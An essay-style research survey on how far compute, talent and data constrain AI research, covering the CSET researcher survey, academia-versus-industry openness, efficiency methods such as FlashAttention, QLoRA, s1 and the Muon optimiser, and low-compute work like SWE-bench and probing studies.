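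The evidence on whether academic or industry groups are more open is mixed. Among 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, Besiroglu and colleagues found that all-academic teams released their code 81 percent of the time. Their regression puts the rate for all-industry teams at about 49 percent, a rough estimate given so few papers. Coakley and colleagues compared how often academic and industry-affiliated papers documented seven items, including code, data and hardware, for each conference and year. Industry-affiliated papers had the higher rate in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, a difference that chance could explain. Academic papers did better until 2017 and industry papers from 2018 on. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive edge. If so, good documentation in their published papers is weak evidence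 of how well they document the rest of their research.

Companies disclose much less about their models. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and made the code open source for only four. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose and reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the least disclosed areas. Part of the fall may come from stricter scoring. The project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the team tightened the criteria for several indicators that year and scored four companies for the first time.

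When companies keep their research secret, industry's share of papers and citations falls, but its share of notable models hardly changes because companies still announce their products. The gap between these two shares may therefore widen even if neither sector's research changes.

### What the shares show about returns to compute

A sector's share of output does not give a credible estimate of what an additional GPU contributes. Suppose, for illustration, that industry has 100 times as much research compute as academia. In 2025, industry produced 87 notable models to academia's one. Attributing the whole difference to compute gives an elasticity of log 87 ÷ log 100, or 0.97, which means that doubling compute would nearly double output. But in 2024, industry published about one AI paper for every six from academia. The same calculation then gives an elasticity of −0.39, which would mean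 that more compute reduces output.

The shares are better evidence for a threshold. Universities have almost disappeared from the list of the largest models but remain prolific in research that costs less, as one would expect if training a leading model had a minimum cost that few universities could pay. A group needs enough compute to take part, but the shares do not show how much a company gains from having more than that. Measuring the gain would require output and compute figures for each company, and companies rarely publish their compute figures.

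The shares also cannot separate the effect of compute from that of industry's other advantages. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* attributes the dominance of a few companies to data and skilled staff as well as computing power. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson name the same three inputs. They note that WhatsApp users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020, a volume of data that no university project could generate, and that companies hire most new AI PhDs. A cleaner test needs compute to change while data and staff stay the same, so some researchers have studied how universities with unequal access to GPUs fared after 2012.

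## The view that talent and data matter more

Supporters of this view argue that compute is seldom what most limits machine learning research. They say that counts of notable models cover only a small and unusually expensive part of the field, and that most researchers would gain more from better colleagues or better data. Their main evidence is a 2022 survey of American AI researchers by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research institute. CSET concluded from the survey that compute is not an "all-purpose lever" for AI progress.

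Micah Musser, the lead author of CSET's 2023 report on the survey, argued for this view in *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT* (2023), an opinion piece in The Hill. Most graphs of rapidly growing compute use come from a single database of notable models. About 75 percent of the 25 most recent models in it with known compute were language models, but far fewer than three-quarters of AI researchers worked on language models. The graphs therefore show how quickly compute use grew in one research topic and are weak evidence of what a typical researcher needs.

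### Whether ideas are scarcer than compute

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, makes a similar argument about frontier research. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that people in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to demonstrate them convincingly. He thinks compute is now plentiful enough that ideas are the scarcer input. AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, needed two GPUs. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which Sutskever equates to about two of today's.

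These examples are all successes, so they show how much compute the winning experiment used but not how much went into ideas that failed. Patel objected that the transformer became famous only after people tested it at larger and larger scales, and asked how a company with 50 ideas could find the next transformer without a frontier lab's compute. Sutskever replied that rivals spend much of their money on serving customers and building products, so the gap in research compute is smaller than it looks. He also conceded that more compute helps a company build the best system, especially when everyone uses the same approach. His company has raised $3 billion, so his argument is about whether a very well-funded group needs even more, and most universities are far from that position.

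Some researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also considered ideas most important, but two of them said the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. An experienced researcher can reject some bad ideas without experiments, but testing the rest takes compute, so a shortage of good ideas can be partly a shortage of compute.

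### The CSET survey

CSET collected 27,172 email addresses of people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021 while at an American institution. Most of these people were academics, so CSET added 3,894 addresses of people in industry, whom it found on LinkedIn by job title or by technical work at AI start-ups. It sent the main survey in June 2022. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete and 123 partial replies. Of those who completed the survey, 67 percent worked in academia, 29 percent in industry and 3 percent in government.

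The survey's response rate was about 1.7 percent. Musser answered this concern at a 2023 CSET event, *How Important is Compute to the Future of AI*, saying that many of the addresses were probably no longer in use and that the number of replies mattered more than the rate. A sample of this size keeps random error to about 5 percentage points, but it doesn't correct for differences between the people who replied and those who did not. According to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the core results stayed the same when the team added 47 replies collected through professional networks. This is only a weak check, because those people were volunteers too.

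The survey asked about respondents' own projects and about the field as a whole. The answers point in different directions.

| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First spending priority if their project's budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Strongly agree that it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 59% | 47% |
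| Strongly agree that it will drive AI progress in the next decade | 35% | 40% | 44% |

Respondents ranked talent far ahead of other factors in their own projects. This is weak evidence about what they lacked, because every project needs skill and people like to credit their successes to it. For 67 percent of respondents, their most significant project of the previous five years was also the one that used the most compute.

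The budget question is better because it makes people choose. But the 52 percent for talent combines two answers, hiring researchers and hiring programmers or engineers, so compute's share may have been closer to the share for each answer than the table suggests.

CSET also asked how often in the past two years respondents had rejected, revised or abandoned a project because they lacked compute, data or available researchers. Respondents did all three more often for lack of data than for lack of compute. They also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of researchers than for lack of compute, but the two did not differ significantly as reasons for revising a project. Still, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, and only 43 percent had never rejected one for that reason.

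When asked about the field, respondents ranked compute first for the past decade. A larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), found something similar. Its respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been if various inputs had been halved over the previous decade. On average, they thought a smaller fall in the cost of compute would have slowed progress the most, and less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms the least. Individual answers varied widely, and respondents thought every input had mattered substantially.

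Both sets of answers can be right. A field may advance through a few very large projects while most of its members work on smaller ones, often using models that someone else trained. Extra compute could then be decisive for the field's best-known results but of little use to the median researcher.

Respondents expected compute to matter less in future and better algorithms to matter more, with strong agreement on algorithms rising from 31 to 53 percent. CSET's report treats this forecast with caution, suggesting that researchers may prefer progress that depends on their own creativity to progress from using more compute. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes this passage in *AI innovation race*.

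### Academics, industry and heavy users

CSET found only a small gap in compute use between academics and industry researchers. Academics had spent significantly less on compute for their most compute-intensive project, but their GPU-hours did not differ significantly. Gelles and colleagues trust the GPU-hours more, partly because academics often use university machines that cost their project nothing. They acknowledge that academics may have used slower GPUs, in which case equal GPU-hours would hide a difference in compute.

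Academics were more likely to report that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, but they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their future contributions. According to Gilbert + Tobin's summary, 35 percent called better computing resources a significant reason to leave for industry, while 70 percent cited better pay.

These comparisons provide little evidence about frontier labs. The survey had about 120 industry respondents, spread over companies of all sizes. Musser distinguishes a general divide between industry and academia from the advantage of a few very rich companies, and the survey can test only for the general divide.

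Heavy users were the clear exception to the overall pattern. Respondents whose projects had used the most GPU-hours worried most about having too little compute, changed their plans because of it more often, and were more likely to make it their top budget priority. Academics among them were the most worried group. Having little compute does not by itself explain these concerns, because light users should then have complained most.

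### How adaptation hides a shortage

Gelles and Kinoshita, from the survey team, offer another explanation for why light users of compute report little concern about it. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), they say that academics without much compute have already learned to work without it by settling into subfields and projects that need little. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things" and added that such projects could fill several lifetimes.

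This can hide a real constraint, as an invented example shows. A university group spends $100,000 a year on one doctoral student and a few GPUs, and publishes two small papers a year. A larger project would be worth twenty of these papers, but it would need 200,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $400,000 at $2 an hour. Each additional student would cost $100,000 a year and add two small papers a year. The group's yearly output, counted in small papers, would depend on how it spent any extra money.

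| Extra money | Output if spent on students | Output if spent on compute |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 4 | 2 |
| $400,000 | 10 | 20 |

If CSET asked this group how it would spend a doubled budget, the group would truthfully say that it would hire. The extra $100,000 would buy only a quarter of the compute that the large project needs, and the group already has enough compute for the small papers. The group would also say that it had never rejected, revised or abandoned a project for lack of compute, because it never considered the large one. But $400,000 spent on compute would produce twice as much as the same amount spent on students. The group is therefore limited by talent if the budget increase is small and by compute if it is large, and CSET's budget question covered only a doubling.

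In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) found that 51.2 percent of their participants expected AI research to progress at least twice as fast if compute were unlimited. The question concerned the whole field, and Gelles and colleagues point out that there was no equivalent question about talent or data.

The CSET survey is also consistent with researchers adapting to limited compute. A lack of compute was a less common reason than a lack of researchers for rejecting a project, but about as common a reason for revising one. Researchers who plan around the GPUs they have will seldom propose a project that needs far more, though they may still have to scale back some experiments.

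Adaptation doesn't prove that light users are short of compute. Some of them chose their topics out of interest and would gain nothing from more GPUs. At the CSET event, Musser acknowledged that access may determine which kind of research people enter, but argued that extra compute may not help them once they are there. Researchers also adapt to shortages of colleagues and data, so the survey may understate those too. The bias is probably larger for compute, because researchers know how many GPUs they can use before they choose a topic, but often discover problems with data only after starting.

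### Changes since 2022

CSET finished collecting survey responses months before ChatGPT's release and drew most of its sample from people who had published by 2021. Large language models have since become a much bigger part of the field. Hao and colleagues found 5,889 papers on foundation models at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Musser's point that language models are an exception is therefore weaker than when he made it. Many of the new papers use existing models, which takes far less compute than training one, so the survey's result may still hold for much of this work.

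Academics still disagreed in 2026 about how much research depends on compute. Yi Ma and Pasquale Minervini pointed to work done with one GPU, while Mengdi Wang argued that research had become impossible without compute. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and John Thickstun said that the minimum resources needed to take part were rising. Successful work on one GPU shows that some projects still need little compute, but it doesn't show what the same researchers would have done with more. The rising minimum matters because groups can adapt only while worthwhile projects remain within reach. If even the smallest useful experiment came to need more compute than the group in the example has, the group could no longer plan around the shortage and would start to report it.

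### What a new survey would have to ask

A new survey would have to include questions about projects that researchers never proposed. Lee and colleagues came closer to this than CSET did, by asking whether more compute would have made respondents' work more valuable. Almost as many respondents said never or rarely (31.4 percent) as said often or always. Lee and colleagues did not specify how much compute, or ask whether spending the same money on people would have done more good.

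A better question would offer each respondent several sums, such as $50,000, $500,000 and $5 million, and ask whether they would spend each one entirely on compute, staff or data, and what they would work on. If light users of compute chose staff at every level, the second view would be much stronger. If they switched to compute at the larger sums and named different projects, the CSET result would mostly reflect adaptation.

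The choice of respondents matters as much as the wording. New doctoral students who have not yet picked a topic have had less time than established researchers to adapt to the compute they have, and people who have left a subfield could say whether a lack of compute drove them out. The survey would need to record GPU types as well as hours. It would also need to follow up with a random sample of non-respondents until most of them replied, to show how much those who responded without follow-up differ from everyone else.

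Technopolis' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, a questionnaire for the British government, covers current users' present use, expected growth and barriers to access. Organisations and research groups are each asked to send one combined reply. This format suits a government planning how much capacity to buy, but it can miss disagreements within a group and researchers who gave up on compute-intensive work.

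*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the British government plans to expand its AI Research Resource, a set of shared supercomputers, to twenty times its 2025 size by 2030. The expansion will be a good opportunity to ask researchers now which projects they would start if they had far more compute, and to survey them again later to see whether those who received it started them.

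## The view that scarcity produces efficient methods

Supporters of this view argue that a shortage of compute pushes researchers towards methods that need less. A company can often improve a model by training it for longer on more chips, while a university group has to find a more efficient method or drop the project. The search takes little compute, because researchers can compare two versions of a small model. Once somebody publishes an efficient method, every other group can use it, including those with the most compute. The best-known example is probably the Chinese company DeepSeek, but four methods from American university groups and hobbyists support the view more directly.

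### Doing the same work with less memory

A transformer's central operation is attention, which scores how relevant each token in a text is to every other token. A text of N tokens gives a table of N × N scores, so 8,000 tokens produce 64 million. The standard method computes the whole table, writes it to the GPU's main memory, and reads it back to turn the scores into weights and average the tokens' values. GPUs do arithmetic much faster than they move data, so they spend much of this time waiting for data.

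Tri Dao, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and his colleagues removed most of these transfers in *FlashAttention* (2022), which they tested on A100s. Their program loads the data in blocks that fit into the small, fast memory on the chip and computes the scores one block at a time. For each token, it keeps a running total and rescales the partial average when a new block arrives. The result matches the standard one apart from rounding, but the program never stores the full table, so memory use grows in proportion to N instead of N² (*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, 2025).

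According to *Advancing Transformer Architecture in Long-Context Large Language Models* (2023), the number of transfers falls from the order of Nd + N² to N²d²/M, where d is the number of values that represent each token and M is the size of the fast memory. If d is 64 and the fast memory holds 50,000 values, d²/M is about 0.08, so a long text needs roughly a twelfth of the transfers, ignoring constant factors. The same survey cites speedups of up to 7.6 times on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and memory savings of up to 20 times. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives a more typical speedup of 2 to 3 times over standard code.

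Memory is also the main obstacle to fine-tuning a large model. For each parameter, ordinary training uses two bytes to store the parameter, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), and eight for two running averages. For 65 billion parameters, this takes 780 gigabytes, or the memory of ten A100s. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers and Pagnoni (2023) at the University of Washington fine-tuned a model of this size on one 48-gigabyte GPU.

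They stored each original parameter in four bits, which shrank the model to about 33 gigabytes. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so they spaced the values to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained parameters usually follow. They then froze the compressed parameters and trained only two small matrices, A and B, added to a layer. For an input x, the layer now computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. B can be 4,096 by 16 and A 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,000 entries, less than 1 percent as many. Only these entries need gradients and running averages.

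Dettmers and Pagnoni's best model reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's level on the Vicuna benchmark after 24 hours of fine-tuning on one GPU. The benchmark is a short set of chat questions, so the two models were not necessarily equally capable. The saving applies only to fine-tuning, because running the finished model means converting the parameters back to higher precision, as *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) points out. Still, experiments took few enough resources that Dettmers and Pagnoni could fine-tune more than 1,000 models, including sizes they could not have fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

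### Reasoning from 1,000 examples

In 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but did not publish the method. In *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and elsewhere looked for the simplest way to get similar results. They chose 1,000 questions for difficulty, variety and quality, and paired each with a worked chain of reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on these examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours.

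They also controlled how long the model reasoned. If it ran past a limit, their program ended the reasoning and made it answer. If it tried to stop early, the program added the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work. The resulting model beat o1-preview by up to 27 percent on competition mathematics. Adding "Wait" raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 50 to 57 percent. The test has only 30 problems, so that gain is two more correct answers.

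### Muon and the NanoGPT contest

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets out the rules of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Entrants must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, where loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. They may change almost anything except the data. The contest started from a 45-minute run by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI.

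| Date | Record | Main change | Cost of one run at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's baseline | $12.00 |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon optimiser | $6.64 |
| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | Faster attention over longer texts | $1.34 |
| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Several changes to attention and the optimiser | $0.80 |
| March 2026 | 1.4 minutes | 57 further records, mostly small gains | $0.38 |
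| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Hints from a lookup table | $0.03 |

The current record, 6.7 seconds, dates from 28 October 2026. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut it from 39.9 seconds by using the machine's idle CPUs (general-purpose processors) to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help most with phrases that occur too rarely in a small model's training data for it to learn them. A large model would probably gain less, because it trains on far more text and memorises more of it.

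Muon has spread furthest beyond the contest. It is an optimiser, a rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters. AdamW, the usual optimiser, sets the size of each parameter's change separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. It averages recent gradients and then rescales the average so that all directions of change have roughly equal strength. Without this step, a few directions would usually be much stronger than the others.

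In mathematical terms, Muon takes a matrix G = USVᵀ, where the diagonal entries of S are the strengths of the directions, and replaces it with approximately UVᵀ. Computing U and V exactly would be too slow. Muon instead scales G down to a matrix X and applies the following formula five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. A direction with a strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, and then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1. The formula needs only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly, so Muon adds less than 2 percent to the contest's training time. It cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

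Jordan worked out much of Muon's design in an earlier contest on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. According to *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the optimiser reduced the record training time from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100. When a trial takes seconds, a researcher can test hundreds of variants in an afternoon. But Muon also drew on theory from Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who had suggested this type of formula in a draft that Bernstein sent to Jordan.

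Jordan and colleagues announced Muon in a blog post, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the speedrun's 2025 improvements appeared only in its code repository. Counts of conference papers therefore miss much of this work.

### From the contest to Moonshot's models

Muon's success in a 124-million-parameter model did not establish that it would work in a large one. Jordan scaled the contest's October 2024 code up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That comparison covers all the contest's improvements up to then, not only Muon.

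Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, ran a much larger test. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot's researchers added weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, and adjusted the size of the updates for different parameters. They then trained Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. The model has 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token.

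That run took about 10^23 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. This is about 14,000 times as many as Karpathy's 45-minute run took. A run of that size costs about $230,000, not counting failed attempts. A few dollars were enough to show that Muon was promising, but most university groups could not have paid for the test that made it credible to large developers.

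Moonshot later used Muon to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. This required another modification, MuonClip, which *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) describes as a way to keep training stable. Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5, and *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that developers increasingly use the optimizer for pre-training.

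The contest's other improvements have also spread. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that training a model to GPT-2's level costs about $73, down from $43,000 in 2019, and attributed many of the latest improvements to the contest. Cheaper hardware accounts for roughly a factor of ten in this 600-fold drop.

### Whether the gains shrink with size

Scarcity is less useful to the field if methods that work in small models stop working in large ones. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested this at Stanford in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, comparing AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser's settings separately and measured speedup by the amount of data needed to reach the same loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to reach the loss that Muon reaches with 10 billion, Muon's speedup is 1.4.

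Muon's speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times in the smallest models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon no longer improved average benchmark scores. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. They also found that many earlier claims of a twofold speedup came from poorly tuned baselines. In one widely copied recipe, correcting only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast, a larger gain than any new optimiser achieved over a well-tuned AdamW.

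*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes the decline, reporting a speedup of about 1.4 for Muon from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when researchers rescale the learning rate and weight decay correctly as the model grows. With incorrect scaling, the advantage quickly disappears. The two studies cover almost the same sizes, so the difference in settings probably explains the disagreement. Wen and colleagues predicted their settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models from smaller runs and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. If the prediction was less accurate for Muon, they would have understated its advantage.

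Larger tests favour Muon, though they do not give a comparable speedup. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared the optimisers on models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, with 3 and 8 billion active respectively. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both. This counts against the forecast that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion, although the model designs differ. Unlike AdamW, Muon also kept improving as the batches of data grew. Larger batches let a developer spread a run over more GPUs, so part of Muon's benefit at this scale goes to developers with many GPUs.

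Muon's extra computation may become more of a problem in the largest models. Jordan's group estimated that it would add only 0.5 percent to the computation for a run the size of Llama 3, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. That estimate assumes that no GPU repeats another's work, but *Dion* (2025) objects that the software then available for large runs could not avoid such repetition.

For the contest as a whole, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* finds similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with slightly larger gains in the smaller model. It also notes that some tricks work only at one size. Jordan expects that some of the contest's methods will not scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network.

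A group with few GPUs can also find the method that works best on its own hardware and wrongly conclude that it would work best on a large cluster. A rival study by Semenov and colleagues ranked two other optimisers above Muon, but Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size. Semenov's team appears to have used one to eight H100s, on which small batches are practical, and small batches favour the optimisers it ranked highest.

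### How scarce compute was for the inventors

Most of these researchers had little compute by company standards but a lot by university standards. The NanoGPT contest uses eight H100s and s1 used 16, but few of the academics Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed could use even one. Renting eight for an hour costs only about $16, but most of those academics had no money for it. Wen and colleagues used Google chips equivalent to about 12 H100s, with support from two Google programmes. QLoRA, which runs on one GPU, best fits the view that scarcity produces efficient methods.

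Scarcity also may not have motivated all four methods. Slow memory transfers hold back a company's GPUs as much as a university's, so Dao would have had good reason to write FlashAttention even with a thousand times the hardware. Nobody can observe what the same people would have invented with more compute. They might have found larger savings, or trained bigger models without looking for savings.

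Two of the methods depend on models that companies had already trained and released. Dettmers and Pagnoni's best models started from Meta's LLaMA. The s1 team started from Qwen and took its reasoning examples from Google's Gemini. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the s1 result as evidence that the pre-trained model already had a latent ability to reason.

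The seven GPU-hours for s1 are therefore a small part of the total compute behind it. Pre-training a 32-billion-parameter model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, takes about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or nearly 140,000 GPU-hours, and companies often use far more data. If companies stopped releasing their weights, small groups could still fine-tune older models, but their results would fall further behind the best systems. Work like FlashAttention and Muon depends less on released weights, because researchers can develop and test such methods on small models they train themselves.

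### Whether companies find as many efficient methods

Companies have a stronger financial reason than universities to save compute. Cutting training costs by 10 percent would have saved $1.20 on Karpathy's baseline run but would save $10 million on a $100 million run.

Many of the ideas used in the contest came from companies. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used an AI model to help classify the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times as fast. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, invention accounts for about 14 percent of the gain, though it produced a third of the records after the first 20, compared with only one of those 20. Some of the imported ideas came from companies, such as a limit on the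 model's output scores that Google had used in Gemma 2. QLoRA's small added matrices also came from a company, Microsoft, whose researchers introduced them in 2021.

Some of the largest efficiency gains came from companies with a great deal of compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work METR cites, found that the biggest gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Their examples are the transformer, from Google, and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against training data, which DeepMind derived by training more than 400 models. A small group could have had either idea, but testing a rule about scale requires training models of many sizes.

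Counting published methods does not show which sector finds more, because companies keep some of theirs secret. Researchers in both sectors also seldom report failures, so nobody can calculate how many efficient methods each sector finds per GPU-hour.

AI agents may make the search for such methods depend more on compute. In May 2026 Prime Intellect, a company that sells compute, reported an experiment on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Its agents ran about 10,000 trials and used about 14,000 GPU-hours on H200s to lower the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. They were good at tuning and combining methods but struggled to invent new ones, and they relied on human records to keep improving. At $2 per GPU-hour, this 2 percent improvement cost about $28,000, although a single run in the contest costs very little.

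## Research that needs little compute

Groups with few GPUs can also choose questions where having more GPUs helps less. Building a benchmark, proving a theorem or auditing somebody else's model mostly takes people's time, so a university can do influential work of this kind without matching a company's compute. The economic argument for this choice is comparative advantage, the principle that each group should concentrate on the task for which it gives up the least other work.

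### Comparative advantage

In an invented example, a company and a university group both improve training methods and build benchmarks. In a year, the company could produce either 20 improvements or 10 benchmarks, and the university group either 2 improvements or 4 benchmarks. The company is better at both, but it gives up two improvements for each benchmark it builds, while the university group gives up only half of one.

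| | Company | University | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both split the year equally | 10 improvements, 5 benchmarks | 1 improvement, 2 benchmarks | 11 improvements, 7 benchmarks |
| University builds only benchmarks, company spends 70% of the year on improvements | 14 improvements, 3 benchmarks | 4 benchmarks | 14 improvements, 7 benchmarks |

Specialising gives the field three more improvements without changing the number of benchmarks. If the university then trades two benchmarks for two improvements, it ends up with two of each, one more improvement than before. The company ends up with 12 improvements and 5 benchmarks, two more improvements than before.

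Researchers rarely barter like this; they publish their results, and anyone can use them. The university therefore gains only if the company also publishes its methods or releases its models. If the company keeps its 14 improvements secret, it can still use the university's benchmarks, but the university has given up its own improvement and received nothing in return.

### Benchmarks

*SWE-bench*, a test of programming ability from Princeton and the University of Chicago, is probably the clearest case of an influential project that needed little compute. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept 2,294 that fixed a reported problem and came with suitable tests. A model receives the problem and the old code, and has to write a change that makes the failing tests pass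 without breaking others. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the problems.

Jimenez and colleagues also fine-tuned two open-weight models, which took 456 A100 GPU-hours, or about $900 at $2 an hour. They ran GPT-4 on only a random quarter of the tasks because of their budget. At GPT-4's list price of $60 per million input tokens, a full run with 27,000 tokens per task would have cost about $3,700. The compute for the whole project probably cost thousands of dollars. Much of the work was manual, including setting up a working software environment for each version of the 12 projects.

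According to Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks*, most people ignored SWE-bench, a coding test devised by academics, until the start-up Cognition used it to launch its coding agent, Devin. It then became an industry standard. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) confirms that developers routinely reported scores on SWE-bench Verified when they released frontier models. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by paying experts to review 1,699 tasks and then selecting 500. The test's influence therefore depended partly on companies' publicity and money.

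### Interpretability and theory

Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, requires the model's weights but little compute. *Has It All Been Solved?* (Ignat, Jin and colleagues, 2023) recommends it to academics and cites 2019 work by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning at Stanford on whether Google's BERT represents grammar.

BERT turns each word in a sentence into a list of numbers, or vector. Hewitt and Manning looked for a single matrix B such that, for any two words with vectors h₁ and h₂,

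‖B(h₁ − h₂)‖² ≈ the number of grammatical links between the words

Hewitt and Manning found a matrix that recovered much of the structure of parse trees from BERT's word vectors, even though BERT's training included no parse trees. In the parse tree of "The keys to the cabinet are lost", for example, "keys" and "lost" are one link apart, although four words separate them. The same method did much worse on simpler baselines.

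Running the larger version of BERT on the roughly one million words of training text takes about 7 × 10^14 FLOP, or a few seconds on an H100. Even with many repeated trials, the experiment would cost only a few dollars today. It helped establish probing, which tests what information a model's internal vectors contain, as a standard method. Its effect on how companies build models is harder to trace. A probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

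Theory can need even less compute. In the work behind the Muon optimiser, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse at MIT asked which small change to a parameter matrix lowers the loss most, if the change can stretch no input vector by more than a factor η. For a gradient with singular value decomposition G = USVᵀ, the best change is −ηUVᵀ, which lowers the loss by about η times the sum of the singular values in S. This explains why it makes sense for Muon to give every direction the same strength.

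The derivation needs no GPUs, but it concerns one small step and does not prove that a whole training run will be faster. Experiments in the NanoGPT contest and at Moonshot showed that whole runs were faster, so the theory became influential partly because other people had the compute to test it.

### Audits and replications

Independent evaluation has become more expensive as models have turned into agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Raising a model's reasoning effort, which makes it work longer before answering, lowered its accuracy in most comparisons. This finding is useful to customers, who usually pay more for the extra reasoning, and companies that sell tokens have little reason to publicize it.

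Kapoor and Stroebl published their logs, and other researchers have reused the results. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) looks for cheaper ways to test agents, using 242 evaluations from the leaderboard, which had cost about $46,000 by then. It puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. Comparing ten versions of an agent would cost about $8,000, the price of 4,000 GPU-hours. That is cheap for a company, but most academics in the 2024 survey had no cloud budget.

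Replicating a training method can take more compute, because it involves training models. The Stanford comparison of optimisers gave developers good reason to distrust published speedups, but few university groups had enough compute to run it.

### Strategies proposed for academics

*Choose Your Weapon* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023), by two professors who work on AI for video games, lists options for academics who cannot match companies' compute. One option is to compete on scale, but the paper identifies two obstacles. The first is the compute required, since training an agent to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft took 720 GPUs nine days, or about 155,000 GPU-hours. The second is that doctoral students need first-author papers to get jobs, but a large project needs many people to spend months or years on one paper, and only one of them can be its first author.

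Most of their other strategies avoid the competition, and they are frank about the drawbacks.

| Strategy | Why it might work | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse released models | Researchers understand them poorly | May not directly add new capabilities |
| Use toy problems | A small test can show a method's advantage | Less publicity and perhaps less funding |
| Work in a specialised field | Large companies put little effort into it | Leading conferences may reject the papers |
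| Try ideas that theory says should fail | Failure costs a university less than a company | Grants and hiring favour safer work |
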